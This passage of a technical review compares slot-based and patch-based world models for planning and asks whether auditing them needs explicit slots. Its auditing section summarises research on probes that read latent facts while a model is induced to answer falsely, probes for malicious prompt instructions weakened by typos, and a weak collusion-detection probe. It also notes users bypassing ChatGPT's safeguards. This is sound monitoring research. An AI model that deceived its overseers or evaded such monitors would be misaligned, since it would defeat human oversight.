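| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |

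With good slots, the simplest version did about as well as the full C-JEPA, so neither masking nor proprioception was necessary. Masking helped only when the slots were poor and the model had proprioception. Without proprioception, masking reduced performance with both good and poor slots. The researchers suspect that the masked model was inferring the agent's position from proprioception instead of from interactions between objects. This is plausible for Push-T, because the block's slot contains no evidence of the agent's position when the agent isn't touching the block.

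That explanation cannot account for the gain on CLEVRER, whose videos have no agent and so no proprioception. Masking may teach a model about collisions when many objects collide, but help little when one agent pushes one block. The ten-point difference between SlotContrast and VideoSAUR without either aid also has more than one possible cause, because the new encoder used DINOv3 features instead of DINOv2.

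### Changed colours and changed shapes

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* also tested whether planners still work when scenes look different from those in training. The researchers trained each model on scenes with one standard appearance, then changed one feature at a time, such as the colour of the block, the size of the agent or the angle of the camera.

When the colours of objects in Push-T changed, SlotContrast-WM kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. Changing the background colour hurt all three models, LeWM most. In the cube environment, SlotContrast-WM and DINO-WM both stayed close to their normal success rates. LeWM still performed fairly well when the cube or arm changed, but a new background colour or camera angle brought its success rate close to the 48% that random actions achieve there.

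The researchers conclude that frozen pretrained features are probably the main source of this robustness, since both robust models use them. The experiment does not isolate that cause, because LeWM also differs from the others in representing the whole scene with a single vector. Recolouring the background changes that vector, but a model with patches or slots can keep its representation of the block mostly intact. Testing a single-vector model with pretrained features would help separate the two explanations.

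Every model failed on Push-T when the block or the agent had a new shape. A T-shaped block turns differently from a square one when the agent pushes it at the same point, and no model had been trained on examples that showed the difference. Slots might have let a model recognize the square as a separate object, but that is not enough to predict how the square will move. Zhou and colleagues reported that DINO-WM outperformed earlier planners when it was trained on a variety of shapes. As in the question-answering benchmark, varied training data seems to have provided a benefit that neither representation could provide by itself.

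### Learning to act from rewards

The planners described so far search for actions each time they are given a goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying to increase its reward. Many such agents train on a world model's predictions, so errors in those predictions can lead to a worse policy.

*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) found that good object representations did not ensure a good policy. Its model, DLPWM, represents a scene as particles instead of slots, each with its own position, depth, scale, transparency and appearance. The paper compared DLPWM with DreamerV3, an established agent whose state is not divided into objects, on simulated robot-arm lifting tasks.

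DLPWM reproduced images more accurately than DreamerV3, scoring 0.066 against 0.102 on a measure of visible difference from the real image, where lower is better. When the objects had combinations of shape and colour missing from training, the scores were 0.064 and 0.096. Neither model did worse on the new combinations, so this test could reveal little advantage in generalization for an object-based model. The two models performed about equally over 15-step predictions.

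On the cube-lifting task, DLPWM's policies learned to reach the cube but had trouble grasping and lifting it, and they earned less reward than DreamerV3's. Ferraro and colleagues examined DLPWM's particles around 39 moments of contact. The particles' description of the cube began to change up to ten frames before the arm touched it, although the arm's approach should not have affected the cube. They suggest that this instability disrupts the policy when precision matters most. They used only two training runs and did not test this explanation by removing the instability.

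STICA, another agent from 2025, did much better. The agent, from *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, learns its slots from pixels, without pretrained features. Its test environment was Safety Gym, where a simulated robot sees the world through a forward-facing camera and has to reach targets or press buttons among other objects. STICA's average reward over eight tasks was 12.38, compared with 10.20 for DreamerV3 and 8.39 for TWM, a transformer-based agent without slots. But on the simplest task, with few objects, DreamerV3 scored 19.13 and STICA scored 13.63.

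Slots alone accounted for little of the improvement. The researchers removed STICA's components one by one on two of the tasks. A version that kept the slot-based world model but used an ordinary policy did only marginally better than TWM. Letting the policy read the slots separately produced a noticeable gain. The largest gain seems to have come from a mechanism that estimates how relevant each slot is to the decision and reduces attention to less relevant ones, such as buttons that are not the current target. The slots contributed indirectly by giving this mechanism separate objects to choose between. Access to separate objects does not guarantee success either, since the policy in the cube-lifting experiment could already read the particles separately.

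### Training on what an action changes

Slots also do not tell a model which changes its own actions caused. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, address this by saving the full state of a simulator and running it twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. They train the model to predict the difference between the two futures:

Δz = z(action) − z(reference).

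If a ball is already rolling and the agent pushes a cube elsewhere in the scene, the ball's motion is the same in both runs and cancels out, leaving only the cube's motion.

They first tried this in an artificial system with a separate slot for each of four objects and three irrelevant variables. In training, the irrelevant variables were strongly correlated with the action. A model that had to send the action to a single slot chose an irrelevant one in every test case, so even perfectly separated slots did not prevent it from attributing an effect to the wrong cause. With an additional training signal that showed which slot had changed first, the model chose the right object 99.95% of the time, though the researchers had also adjusted a setting that sharpens the choice.

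Resani and Shi also re-implemented C-JEPA's masking and compared it with their own method on Push-T, using the same VideoSAUR slots for both. Their method did better on all six measures in all three training runs. Its error in predicting the next state was 30% lower, and when an action had an effect, its error in predicting that effect was 12% lower. Masking was no better than chance at identifying which slots would respond to an action. However, Resani and Shi were testing their own method, and its paired runs may have given their model more information than the ordinary recordings that masking learns from.

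They controlled for this advantage in experiments with LeWM, which uses a single vector instead of slots. They trained two versions on the same pairs of runs, but only one learned to match the differences between the runs in each pair. That version's error in predicting an action's effects was 28.4% lower, so this training signal also helps a model without slots. But when they added the signal to LeWM's planner, success rates stayed within three percentage points of the original, so the better predictions did not noticeably improve planning.

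### Separating slots from pretrained features

The two comparisons that hold the visual features fixed provide the best evidence about slots themselves. In question answering, slots helped mainly when the answering network was small or the data limited. In planning, they at first lowered success by 30 points and needed a new predictor and masking to come close to DINO-WM again. SlotContrast-WM suggests that better slots can replace the masking. Slots added no information to DINOv2's patches in either case, because the encoder computes slots from those patches and can only select and reorganize what they contain.

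The robustness to new colours more likely comes from pretrained features than from slots, since DINO-WM kept much of it without slots. STICA is the main exception to the use of pretrained features, but its results come from familiar tasks, so they do not show how slots learned from scratch would handle a change of appearance.

The clearest advantage of slots is that they describe a scene in a form that takes less compute to use, but the size of the saving depends on whether one counts the encoder's training. Before *Better Slots, Better Worlds* could train a world model on Push-T, its slot encoder needed 100,000 training steps, each with 128 clips of four frames, or about 51 million frames. DINO-WM has no such stage. The compute saved would make up for this training if a robot makes many plans in the same surroundings, but might not if it often has to retrain its encoder for new ones.

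The planning studies also match the number of imagined futures rather than planning time, which puts slots at a disadvantage. In the time DINO-WM takes to make one plan, C-JEPA could evaluate more than eight times as many futures. Comparing them at equal planning time would show whether the extra search makes up for the detail that slots discard.

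## Whether auditing a world model requires explicit slots

Auditing may give a company that wants to put a robot in a kitchen a reason to prefer slots, apart from speed or success rates. Suppose the robot must clear a table without its arm touching a cup. Its planner can check each plan against the future that the world model predicts. An audit has to establish that some part of the model's state represents the cup and that the predictions depend on that part, because the check protects the cup only if both are true.

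### Why safety proposals want a world model people can inspect

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. A rule about the cup needs all three, because contact results from a motor command and can't be determined from the command alone.

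They argue that testing cannot give the same assurance, since testers may miss a failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Barez and colleagues also start from the limits of behavioural tests, and they make a similar demand in their case for looking inside models.

A proof about a world model is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe over n steps in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least

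(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, this is 90.5% for 100 steps and 36.8% for 1,000. They say the world model, or its relevant parts, should be open to auditing or monitoring while the system runs, because a designer's assumptions may hold only part of the time.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would provide. Level 0 has no world model, and level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that humans have proposed. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law, and level 5 uses no world model, only rules that hold in every possible world. None of these definitions includes slots. DINO-WM and C-JEPA would presumably both start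 at level 1, since giving a model slots does not explain what is in them.

A separate ranking covers safety specifications. At level 4, a specification is a logical formula, but uninterpreted neural networks connect some of its terms to the physical world. In the kitchen example, the formula might be "never touch(arm, cup)", with one network recognizing cups and another recognizing contact. A network that finds the cup among patch tokens could fill this role just as well as one that reads a slot. Level 5 requires people to audit every part of the specification.

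Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest instead listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check them all. A cup on a table is much easier to model interpretably and accurately than a child who might reach for it.

### What researchers claim for slots

Kim writes that an undivided state "becomes difficult to intervene on, inspect, or search over", but adds that dividing a scene into objects can fail with clutter, deformable objects and fluids. Zidan and colleagues call object-centric states more interpretable, but also caution that these states depend on the assumption that the environment divides cleanly into separate things.

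*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) comes closest to claiming that explicit slots are necessary. One of its captions reads, "Reasoning and explaining on the object-level requires object representations." But the system it describes has no slots and gets its objects from pretrained detectors. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) does use slots, but it describes discreteness as the essential property for understanding AI models, meaning that codes take one of a limited number of values. It rates plain Slot Attention as only partly open to inspection and not open to correction.

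These claims are either that slots help or that an explanation in terms of objects needs some representation of objects. Neither implies that a dense model is impossible to audit. That stronger claim is still worth testing, because a developer or regulator who believed it would have to rule out most large pretrained video models.

### Four requirements for an audit

An auditor needs a finite list of units to check, or the audit has no natural end. Slots provide this list, so a model with seven slots has seven units to check. A dense state is also finite, but its units are squares of the image, and the auditor has to work out which of them belong together. Slots are unlabeled because they have no fixed order. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (2023) adds a position code to each slot to help the next module identify which concept it holds, but an auditor of an ordinary slot model has to find the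 slot for a particular object, such as a cup, some other way.

The units must also match objects that people recognize, which slots do not guarantee. After training, a slot may represent a stripe or rectangle of the image instead. Good performance is not evidence of a match either. C-JEPA's slots split objects and mixed them with the background, yet it planned nearly as well as DINO-WM. The identifiability theorems give conditions under which slots will match objects, but those conditions do not hold in an ordinary kitchen. Confirming a match requires test scenes in which people have marked the objects.

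Even if the auditor finds the cup's position in one slot, the predictor may be getting it from somewhere else. If the predictor receives only slots, everything it can use about the scene must come from them, but the cup's position may be in more than one slot. Brady and colleagues found slots that contained some information about other objects, so the arm's slot might hold a second copy of the cup's position. Designers can also give the predictor other inputs, as C-JEPA does with proprioception.

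Finally, the auditor has to be able to change one unit and leave the others intact. Overwriting a slot does not alter the numbers in any other slot. In a dense state, even a small edit can spread to other objects. Take the matrix from the start, with rows a + b and a − b, where a describes the cube and b the ball. An auditor who wants to move the cube by δ, and who treats the first row as the cube, would change that row to a + b + δ. The rest of the network can still recover each object from half the sum and half the difference of the rows, but now gets

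cube: a + δ/2,
ball: b + δ/2.

Both objects have moved half as far as intended. Adding δ to both rows would have moved the cube by δ and left the ball in place. An auditor who knows the code can therefore make clean edits without slots.

In a model with slots, editing one slot leaves the others unchanged only until the predictor runs. The slots then exchange information, as they should, because a cup that the arm pushes may knock over a glass. An auditor needs further evidence to tell whether the resulting changes are correct.

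### Making the contents of a slot readable

A slot that holds exactly one cup is still a vector of perhaps 256 unlabelled numbers. *Neural Concept Binder* turns such vectors into short lists of symbols. It starts with SysBinder, a variant of Slot Attention that divides each slot into blocks, so that one block can come to hold an object's colour and another its shape. Training uses only the reconstruction of unlabeled images. A clustering algorithm then sorts each block's encodings from many images into groups, which serve as concepts. The system stores one or more typical encodings, enc, for each concept. For a new object, it compares block z with the stored encodings and assigns the concept with the closest match:

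l* = argminₗ d(encₗ, z),

where d measures distance. The result for one object might be A3, B1, H5, where the letter names the block and the number names the concept.

A user can then ask for examples of A3, compare examples of H5 and H1, or see which concepts are close together. The most useful check is to replace one block with the stored encoding of another concept and have the decoder draw the result. If only the colour of the cup changes, the block probably holds colour. The user can also correct the concepts by merging two clusters that both mean purple, deleting a bad example or adding a missing one.

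The paper warns that concepts learned without labels may not match what people know about a subject. It also notes that continuous codes can leak, meaning they carry information beyond the concept they are supposed to represent. Replacing them with symbols prevents this for any later module that receives only the symbols, and the paper reports that performance on its tasks was preserved. But rounding the codes to symbols could be a problem for a safety rule. If the nearest concepts for position were 5 cm apart, the symbols could not show that an arm had missed a cup by 3 cm. The interventions also test the decoder that draws images, while a world model's auditor needs to know what the predictor does with the same block.

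*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* works with photographs. A pretrained detector proposes boxes, and the system discards those that are too small, too large, uncertain or redundant. A second pretrained model scores the whole image and a crop of each box on a list of concepts that people can understand. The classifier that combines these scores into a decision is linear, so a person can see how much each concept contributed. One test uses classes defined by logical rules, such as "pair of pets", and the paper reports better results than concept models that use only the whole image.

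Two design choices limit what this explains. The first is that the classifier receives scores for the whole image as well as for the crops, so a decision that seems to depend on a cup may depend partly on the kitchen around it. An audit has to rule out this second route. The other choice is how to combine the crops' scores. Listing them one after another keeps the objects separate but takes (k + 1)C numbers for k boxes. The paper also tries pooling them by sum, maximum or count, which takes only C numbers. But a sum over crops no longer records which colour goes with which shape, so the binding problem returns in the part of the system that is supposed to explain its decisions.

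Both systems process still images, so neither has a predictor to audit. But they show that readable objects can come from sources other than slots, and that slots need considerable extra work before a person can read them.

### Reading facts from a model without slots

The best reply from the emergent side comes from language. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, read whole statements out of a model that has no place reserved for any person or object. They gave Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, short texts about two people. Each person has a country, an occupation and a favourite food, which makes six facts such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). The method has three steps:

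1. Four simple probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods, examine the vector at every word. Each one reports the value that fits best, or nothing if none fits well enough.
2. For each country, occupation and food, a measure of binding similarity picks out the name it goes with most strongly.
3. The method combines each pair into a statement.

The second step builds on binding IDs, the indices that Feng and Steinhardt found. To find the part of the vectors that holds them, Feng and colleagues first made the indices useless. They moved both people's indices to the midpoint between them and did the same for the countries, which leaves the model guessing who lives where. They then pushed the two names apart along a direction x and the two countries apart along a direction y, and measured F(x, y), the average probability of the correct answers. F should rise above 0.5 only when x and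 y match as indices. The matrix of second derivatives,

H = ∂²F/∂x∂y,

summarizes which directions match. The 50 strongest dimensions, out of 5,120, were enough to capture the binding.

They confirmed this by swapping just those 50 dimensions between two names, which made the model swap its answers. The swap also worked in texts with three people, although they had derived the dimensions from texts with two. Swapping random sets of dimensions could not switch the binding without switching the content too.

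They trained the probes on template sentences and tested them on harder texts. They also made the model unreliable in two ways, by adding the instruction "Always answer the opposite" and by training it to give wrong answers in Spanish. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. Overlap is the number of facts in both the true list and the recovered list, divided by the number in either.

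| Text | Asking: all six facts right | Asking: overlap | Probes: all six facts right | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 1.00 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 93% | 0.98 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 40% | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 |
| Templates, with the instruction | 7% | 0.49 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Short stories, with the instruction | 4% | 0.48 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, after the harmful training | 0% | 0.00 | 9% | 0.68 |

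The instruction ruined the model's answers but barely affected the probes. An auditor would hope for this result because it means the model can represent the text accurately while giving false answers about it. The binding step, which matches values to people, is essential. If a method found every value but assigned half of them to the wrong person, it would get three facts right out of nine distinct facts across the two lists, an overlap of 0.33. The probes had the same score on templates when a random set of dimensions replaced the right one.

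The result in the last row is weaker than the overlap suggests, since the complete list was right only 9% of the time. When a single wrong fact can break a rule, the relevant score is how often the complete list is right. Many of the errors in Spanish probably come from failing to recognize values, since the food probe found the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish stories even before the harmful training.

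Feng and colleagues describe other limits. In a text about three people, the measure of binding did not clearly separate the second person from the third, and it partly reflects word order. In texts about people whose occupations defy gender stereotypes, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, so the internal account itself can be wrong. The method also detects only three kinds of fact, all chosen in advance. Under Kim's definition, a state that describes a fixed text is not yet a world model, because it does not represent a world that actions can change.

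Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, offer a mathematical argument that does cover actions. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures, the family that includes V-JEPA 2 and LeWM. They assume that d hidden variables, such as the coordinates of the arm and the cup, determine each image. Each variable's next value depends on the current variables, the action and some independent noise. The encoder produces d numbers, z, and training minimizes

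−log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − λH(zₜ).

The first term rewards accurate prediction, and the entropy H in the second discourages the encoder from discarding information. The coefficient λ balances the two terms.

They prove that each number in z will then correspond to exactly one hidden variable, in an unknown order and on its own scale, if two main conditions hold. Each image must come from only one possible state, and there must be 2d + 1 actions whose effects on the variables differ enough. With two coordinates each for the arm and the cup, d is 4, so the theorem needs nine such actions. Without these conditions, a model can predict accurately while its numbers remain mixtures of the hidden variables, such as a + b and a − b.

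This would give an auditor separate variables to edit, even though the architecture has no slots. The kitchen example doesn't fully meet either condition. When the arm hides the cup, several positions of the cup give the same image. While the arm is far from the cup, no action changes where the cup will be at the next step, so actions provide no variation for separating the cup's coordinates from the rest. Liu and colleagues report that their method tolerates moderate violations in synthetic tests, but it remains unclear how well it would work for a cup that the robot has learned never to touch.

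### What a successful probe can miss

A probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect. If one of the stories had mentioned a grudge between the two people, the propositional probes could have scored perfectly without revealing whether the model represented the grudge. A probe that detects cups perfectly doesn't show an auditor whether the model also tracks the child's hand beside the cup or plans around it.

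High accuracy can also mislead when the event of interest is rare. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained 100 probes, each to detect whether a box contained one kind of object. When a box holds two objects, the correct answer for the other 98 is "not present", so probes that always gave this answer would be right 98% of the time. The study therefore scored only objects that the text mentions, and warned that even this score could be too high. A probe for contact would have the same problem, because the arm touches nothing in most frames.

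A probe can miss a feature that the model represents. *One Axis and Two Features* describes a puzzle in which a linear probe for one feature scored 0.487, about the same as guessing, while a small neural network scored 0.987 on the same feature. Using more powerful probes everywhere would not solve this problem, because complex probes are more likely to pick up signals that the model does not use, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains.

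Results from one setting may also not carry over to another. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi tested probes that detect malicious instructions in a prompt. When one probe was set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless messages, about three ordinary typos per message lowered its detection rate by 12 percentage points. The typos made no real difference to how the language model responded. Combining readings from several words nearly removed the effect of typos clustered in one place, but only reduced the effect of typos spread through the message.

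*What Happens When a Collusion Probe Only Finds a Thin Signal* reports a similarly disappointing result for a probe with a different goal. Earlier probes had separated honest from deceptive answers in a 70-billion-parameter model with scores of 0.96 to 0.999, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe for detecting agents instructed to collude, in an 8-billion-parameter model, scored about 0.60 to 0.66, and about 0.55 to 0.60 on new scenarios. Both the model and the task changed, so the comparison does not show which caused the lower scores.

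Further training can also invalidate an audit. *A Necessity Check for Linear Safety Probes* quotes a warning from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. A developer would therefore have to repeat the audit after each update, even if the probes still scored well.

Auditors can check a model best when they know the true variables behind the data. Jin and Rinard (2024) formalize this idea in *Latent Causal Probing* and apply it to a language model trained on a synthetic navigation task, where they know exactly how the hidden state produces the text. An auditor working with a robotics simulator also knows the true variables, and can test more directly for omissions by rebuilding the model's state from the named variables alone, running the predictor on the rebuilt state, and measuring how much the prediction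 changes. A large change would mean that the predictor relies on something the named variables leave out.

Slots give an auditor less to search because they contain far fewer numbers than patch tokens, but those numbers can still encode information that nobody thought to look for.

### One rule, two audits

The rule about the cup shows where these difficulties arise. Suppose the robot plans to move the centre of its gripper from 0 to 30 cm along a line across the table. The gripper has a radius of 3 cm and the cup a radius of 4 cm, so they touch when their centres are 7 cm apart. If the cup's centre is at 40 cm, the gripper's centre stops 10 cm from it, leaving a gap of 3 cm between the gripper and the cup.

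The auditor wants to know whether the model would predict contact if the cup were closer, and whether it would do so because of the variable that supposedly holds the cup's position. To test this, the auditor changes that variable to 35 cm and leaves the robot's actions unchanged. The model should now predict that contact begins when the gripper reaches 28 cm. If the cup slides only while the gripper pushes it, the model should also predict that the cup slides 2 cm and stops at 37 cm.

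To find the cup in a slot model, the auditor can decode each slot into a mask and choose the one that covers the cup. This fails if the cup shares a slot with the arm, as the cubes sometimes did in Goswami and colleagues' first attempts, because there would then be no separate cup to edit. In a dense model, the auditor can group patches with an IsSameObject probe or with attention, then use a classifier to find the group that is a cup, but this might merge two similar cups standing together. A segmentation model could draw a cleaner outline, but it would draw the same outline even if the world model did not represent the cup.

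Even with slots, an auditor has to train a probe to read the cup's position, using scenes where that position is known, unless the designer has reserved certain numbers for position, as in iSEE. In a dense model, the average location of the cup's patches gives a rough position. But if the camera shows one metre of table across 518 pixels, a 14-pixel patch covers 2.7 cm, almost as much as the whole gap between gripper and cup. A more precise reading also requires a trained probe. In either design, a probe that is often wrong by 3 cm can't distinguish a near miss from a collision.

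With slots, the auditor can change a cup's encoded distance from the gripper from 40 cm to 35 cm. The auditor averages the slots of many cups at 35 cm, subtracts the average for cups at 40 cm, and adds the difference to this cup's slot. Feng and Steinhardt used the same arithmetic to swap countries. The auditor has to edit every past frame that the predictor receives. If only the latest frame is changed, the state describes a cup that has just jumped 5 cm towards the gripper, and the predictor may continue the motion.

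The edit is much harder in a dense model, where the cup's position depends partly on which tokens carry its features. The auditor has to move those features to other tokens, fill the gap with table features, and deal with traces of the position elsewhere, since vision-language models keep order information even in background tokens. It may be easier to render a second version of the scene with the cup at 35 cm, encode it, and copy its tokens into the original state. The auditor can start with the tokens on the cup and widen the region until the prediction changes. The size of the region then indicates how widely the model spreads information about the cup's position. But if the prediction changes only after every token has been replaced, the auditor has just run the model on a different image, which tests its behaviour without explaining its internal variables.

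**Checking the predicted future.** The auditor now runs the predictor with the planned actions and reads the outcome in the same way for both designs:

| Predicted outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The cup ends at 37 cm | The predictor uses the edited position and represents contact |
| The cup is back at 40 cm | The predictor has the position from another slot, token or frame |
| The cup stays at 35 cm and the gripper overlaps it | The predictor uses the position but does not represent contact |
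| The cup ends at 37 cm, and a distant plate has moved too | The edit changed more than the cup |
| The cup blurs or vanishes | The edit produced a state unlike any that the encoder produces |

The first outcome is more convincing if a random change of the same size does not move the cup to 37 cm, and if the prediction matches the one the model makes from a real or rendered image of a cup at 35 cm.

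The arm also makes auditing harder when it passes in front of the cup. V-JEPA 2's encoder kept information about a hidden ball that its predictor did not use, so the auditor has to read the cup's position from the predicted states, not the encoder's. Slots do not automatically solve this, since SlotContrast performed poorly under occlusion.

A single successful edit is also weak evidence that the edit will work in another kitchen. To be 95% confident that the model fails this test in fewer than 0.1% of cases, an auditor would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. Even then, the result would apply only to scenes like those in the trials. Slots make this many trials easier to run. Once the auditor can reliably identify the cup's slot, they can repeat the same edit to one vector in every scene, whereas in a dense model they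 have to find the right set of tokens each time. A dense model that passed the same 3,000 trials would still have met the same standard.

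## Which approach is likelier to scale to frontier world models

An auditor can choose between slots and patches only if someone builds both kinds of model at the size companies deploy. As of late 2026, the large world models with public designs work on patches or similar tokens, while slots appear in research systems that handle much narrower kinds of video. Slots may scale poorly, or developers may have spent less on them.

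### What the leading models use

V-JEPA 2 is the clearest example of a large-scale world model without explicit object slots. Both it and V-JEPA 2.1 learn by predicting the features of patches, and neither reserves vectors for individual objects. Zidan and colleagues list object-centric states as one of six kinds of representation for world models, but their examples of large-scale pretraining are V-JEPA 2, Google DeepMind's Genie and NVIDIA's Cosmos.

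Genie generates a scene that a user can move through and change. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current version on 27 October, and *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to Google AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, describes what the model can do but not its architecture.

The first Genie learned a discrete code for whatever changed between two frames (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Latent Particle World Models*). *Game Worlds on Tap* describes Genie 2 as a latent diffusion model, which produces video by removing noise from compressed frames. Genie 3 generated one frame at a time and drew on up to a minute of earlier detail, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. None of these mechanisms needs slots, so Genie 4 probably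 has none either, though that is an inference from earlier versions.

*New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) introduced more models in the Cosmos 3 series on 5 November, the newest Cosmos release. NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million samples of actions, according to a summary in its *Beyond VLAs* that the company labels as AI-generated. The older Cosmos-Predict1 turned video into discrete tokens without slots. Cosmos 3 may well work in a similar way, since NVIDIA calls it a video world model, but that label and the training data aren't enough to confirm it.

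The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* mentions newer rivals, including Runway's GWM Worlds 2, which responds to user input and generates audio, as well as World Labs and Decart. A description of what a model produces doesn't show how it works internally, so these systems aren't evidence for or against slots.

### Why patches suit large and varied data

The designer of a slot model has to decide roughly how many objects a scene can contain. That number is hard to choose for some of Google's example prompts for Genie 4. A railway platform crowded with passengers has no obvious number of slots. A stream of pink satin that winds through a meadow could be one object or many folds, and a gallery of thousands of porcelain animals would need more slots than a typical encoder has patches.

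A patch-based model divides all three scenes the same way. Nobody has to define an object before training, so almost any video can serve as data. Daniel and colleagues, who build object-centric models themselves, accept that patches make models scalable and general. They also acknowledge that earlier object-centric models succeeded mostly on simulated scenes, or on simple real ones with isolated objects and little camera motion.

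Robotics gives developers a commercial reason to train models on varied video. The usual way to build a general robot policy is to add an action module to a vision-language model. NVIDIA argues that such a model learns to describe scenes but never learns how they change, so the policy often needs near-identical demonstrations of each task. The company instead starts with a video world model and trains it to predict actions and future camera views together. It reports that these policies cope better with unseen environments and need fewer demonstrations to control a new robot. However, NVIDIA is describing its own products. Neither of the designs it compares uses slots, so the comparison supports learning from video more than it supports patches over slots.

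Dense models also benefit from mature hardware and software. NVIDIA offers a 4-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 policy that runs on a robot's onboard computer and controls the robot at 15 Hz. Slots can share some of this advantage, because hybrids such as DINOSAUR compute them from a dense encoder's patch features, and a better encoder may produce better slots. But a company that already has the dense encoder needs a reason to add a slot stage.

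### What larger models gain and what they still get wrong

Cosmos 3's dataset of 348 million videos shows how much video a dense model can be trained on, but not how much the model improves as a result. The best controlled evidence on how scale affects the choice between patches and slots comes from much smaller experiments. In Kapl and colleagues' question-answering tests, patches overtook slots when the answering network was larger and had 40,000 training images. If that pattern continues, it favours patches at the frontier, but those tests used rendered images and far less data than Cosmos 3.

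The Indian Express reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor. The two versions may differ in data, training and memory as well as size, so the improvement does not show how much scale helped.

Better models still fail to keep objects consistent. Google DeepMind warns that object permanence in Genie 4 "can shift or drift over time", and that this becomes more noticeable in longer simulations, after several complex edits or when the user moves around. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects examples that viewers spotted in Google's own footage. A castle tower changed from square to round within about eleven seconds, and a second castle appeared as the camera moved.

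In another clip, a motorcyclist who started without a helmet reportedly gained one. Google's prompt had asked for a bareheaded driver and a passenger in an open-face helmet. The model may have put the passenger's helmet on the driver, a binding error like those vision-language models make. Or it may have followed the general pattern that motorcyclists wear helmets. As Popular AI points out, viewers' observations are not a controlled test and do not show that Genie 4 lacks an internal representation of space.

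In Xie and Alanwar's main controlled test, all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 lost track of a hidden moving ball within a third of a second. Higher resolution would not automatically help with small objects either. If a cube covers six of 1,369 patches, doubling the resolution in both directions gives it 24 of 5,476. The extra patches capture more detail, but the cube still makes up 0.44% of the total, so a loss averaged over patches gives it no more weight.

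These failures show that scale has not yet solved the problem. It is unclear whether slots would, since SlotContrast also lost track of objects hidden behind others, even in much simpler scenes than a railway platform.

### What seven slots save

C-JEPA planned only 8.6 times as fast as DINO-WM, although its seven slots per frame form over a thousand times fewer pairs than DINO-WM's 256 patches (49 versus 65,536, counting each slot's or patch's attention to itself). The speedup is smaller than the reduction in pairs because comparing pairs is only part of a transformer's computation.

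A standard transformer layer with n tokens of width d needs about

12nd² + 2n²d

multiplications. The first term covers the work on each token separately, and the second covers the interactions between pairs. With d = 384, the width of DINO-WM's patch features, the advantage over 256 patches is:

| Number of slots | Pairs per frame | Saving in pairs | Saving in the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
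| 7 | 49 | 1,337 times | 41 times |
| 25 | 625 | 105 times | 11 times |
| 50 | 2,500 | 26 times | 5.6 times |
| 100 | 10,000 | 6.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 256 | 65,536 | None | None |

Object slots save a lot of computation for a table with a few cups on it, but most of that saving disappears on a street with 100 cars, people and signs. C-JEPA uses six tokens where DINO-WM uses 196 patches, which by the formula should reduce computation by a factor of about 35. The measured speedup was smaller, probably because planning involves other computation and graphics processors handle very small inputs inefficiently.

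The total also depends on how often the predictor runs. Suppose a 12-layer encoder has to process 256 patches before the model can form slots, and the predictor has six layers. To encode one image and predict one step, the dense model needs about 9.1 billion multiplications and the slot model about 6.1 billion, or a third fewer, ignoring the small amount of computation needed to form the slots. A planner that encodes the image once and then runs the predictor for each of 9,000 actions needs about 27 trillion multiplications with patches and 0.7 trillion with slots, a difference of about 40 times.

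Slots appeal much more to people who build planners than to people who build robot policies or video generators, because planners search through thousands of futures and predicting each one with a few slots saves compute. A policy that outputs an action directly doesn't do this search. A video generator can predict with few slots, but it still needs compute to turn them into pixels for every frame.

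Memory may be a better argument for slots in large models. A predictor that can attend to 4,096 vectors at once can hold 16 frames of 256 patches or 585 frames of seven slots. If it covers 16 frames in either form, the saving per layer rises from 41 times to 97, because the number of vector pairs grows with the square of the frame count. A simulator that changes a castle tower after a few seconds could benefit from a longer memory. Old slots would only help if they had kept the tower's shape, and a slot has far less room for such detail than the patches it replaces.

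All these savings come from having few vectors, whether or not each vector holds an object. LeWM gets them with a single vector, and Kapl and colleagues' compressor gets them with seven. That compressor performed nearly as well as slots on two of their three datasets when the answering network was larger. For efficiency to favor slots, they have to beat other forms of compression as well as full sets of patches.

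### Particles and real video

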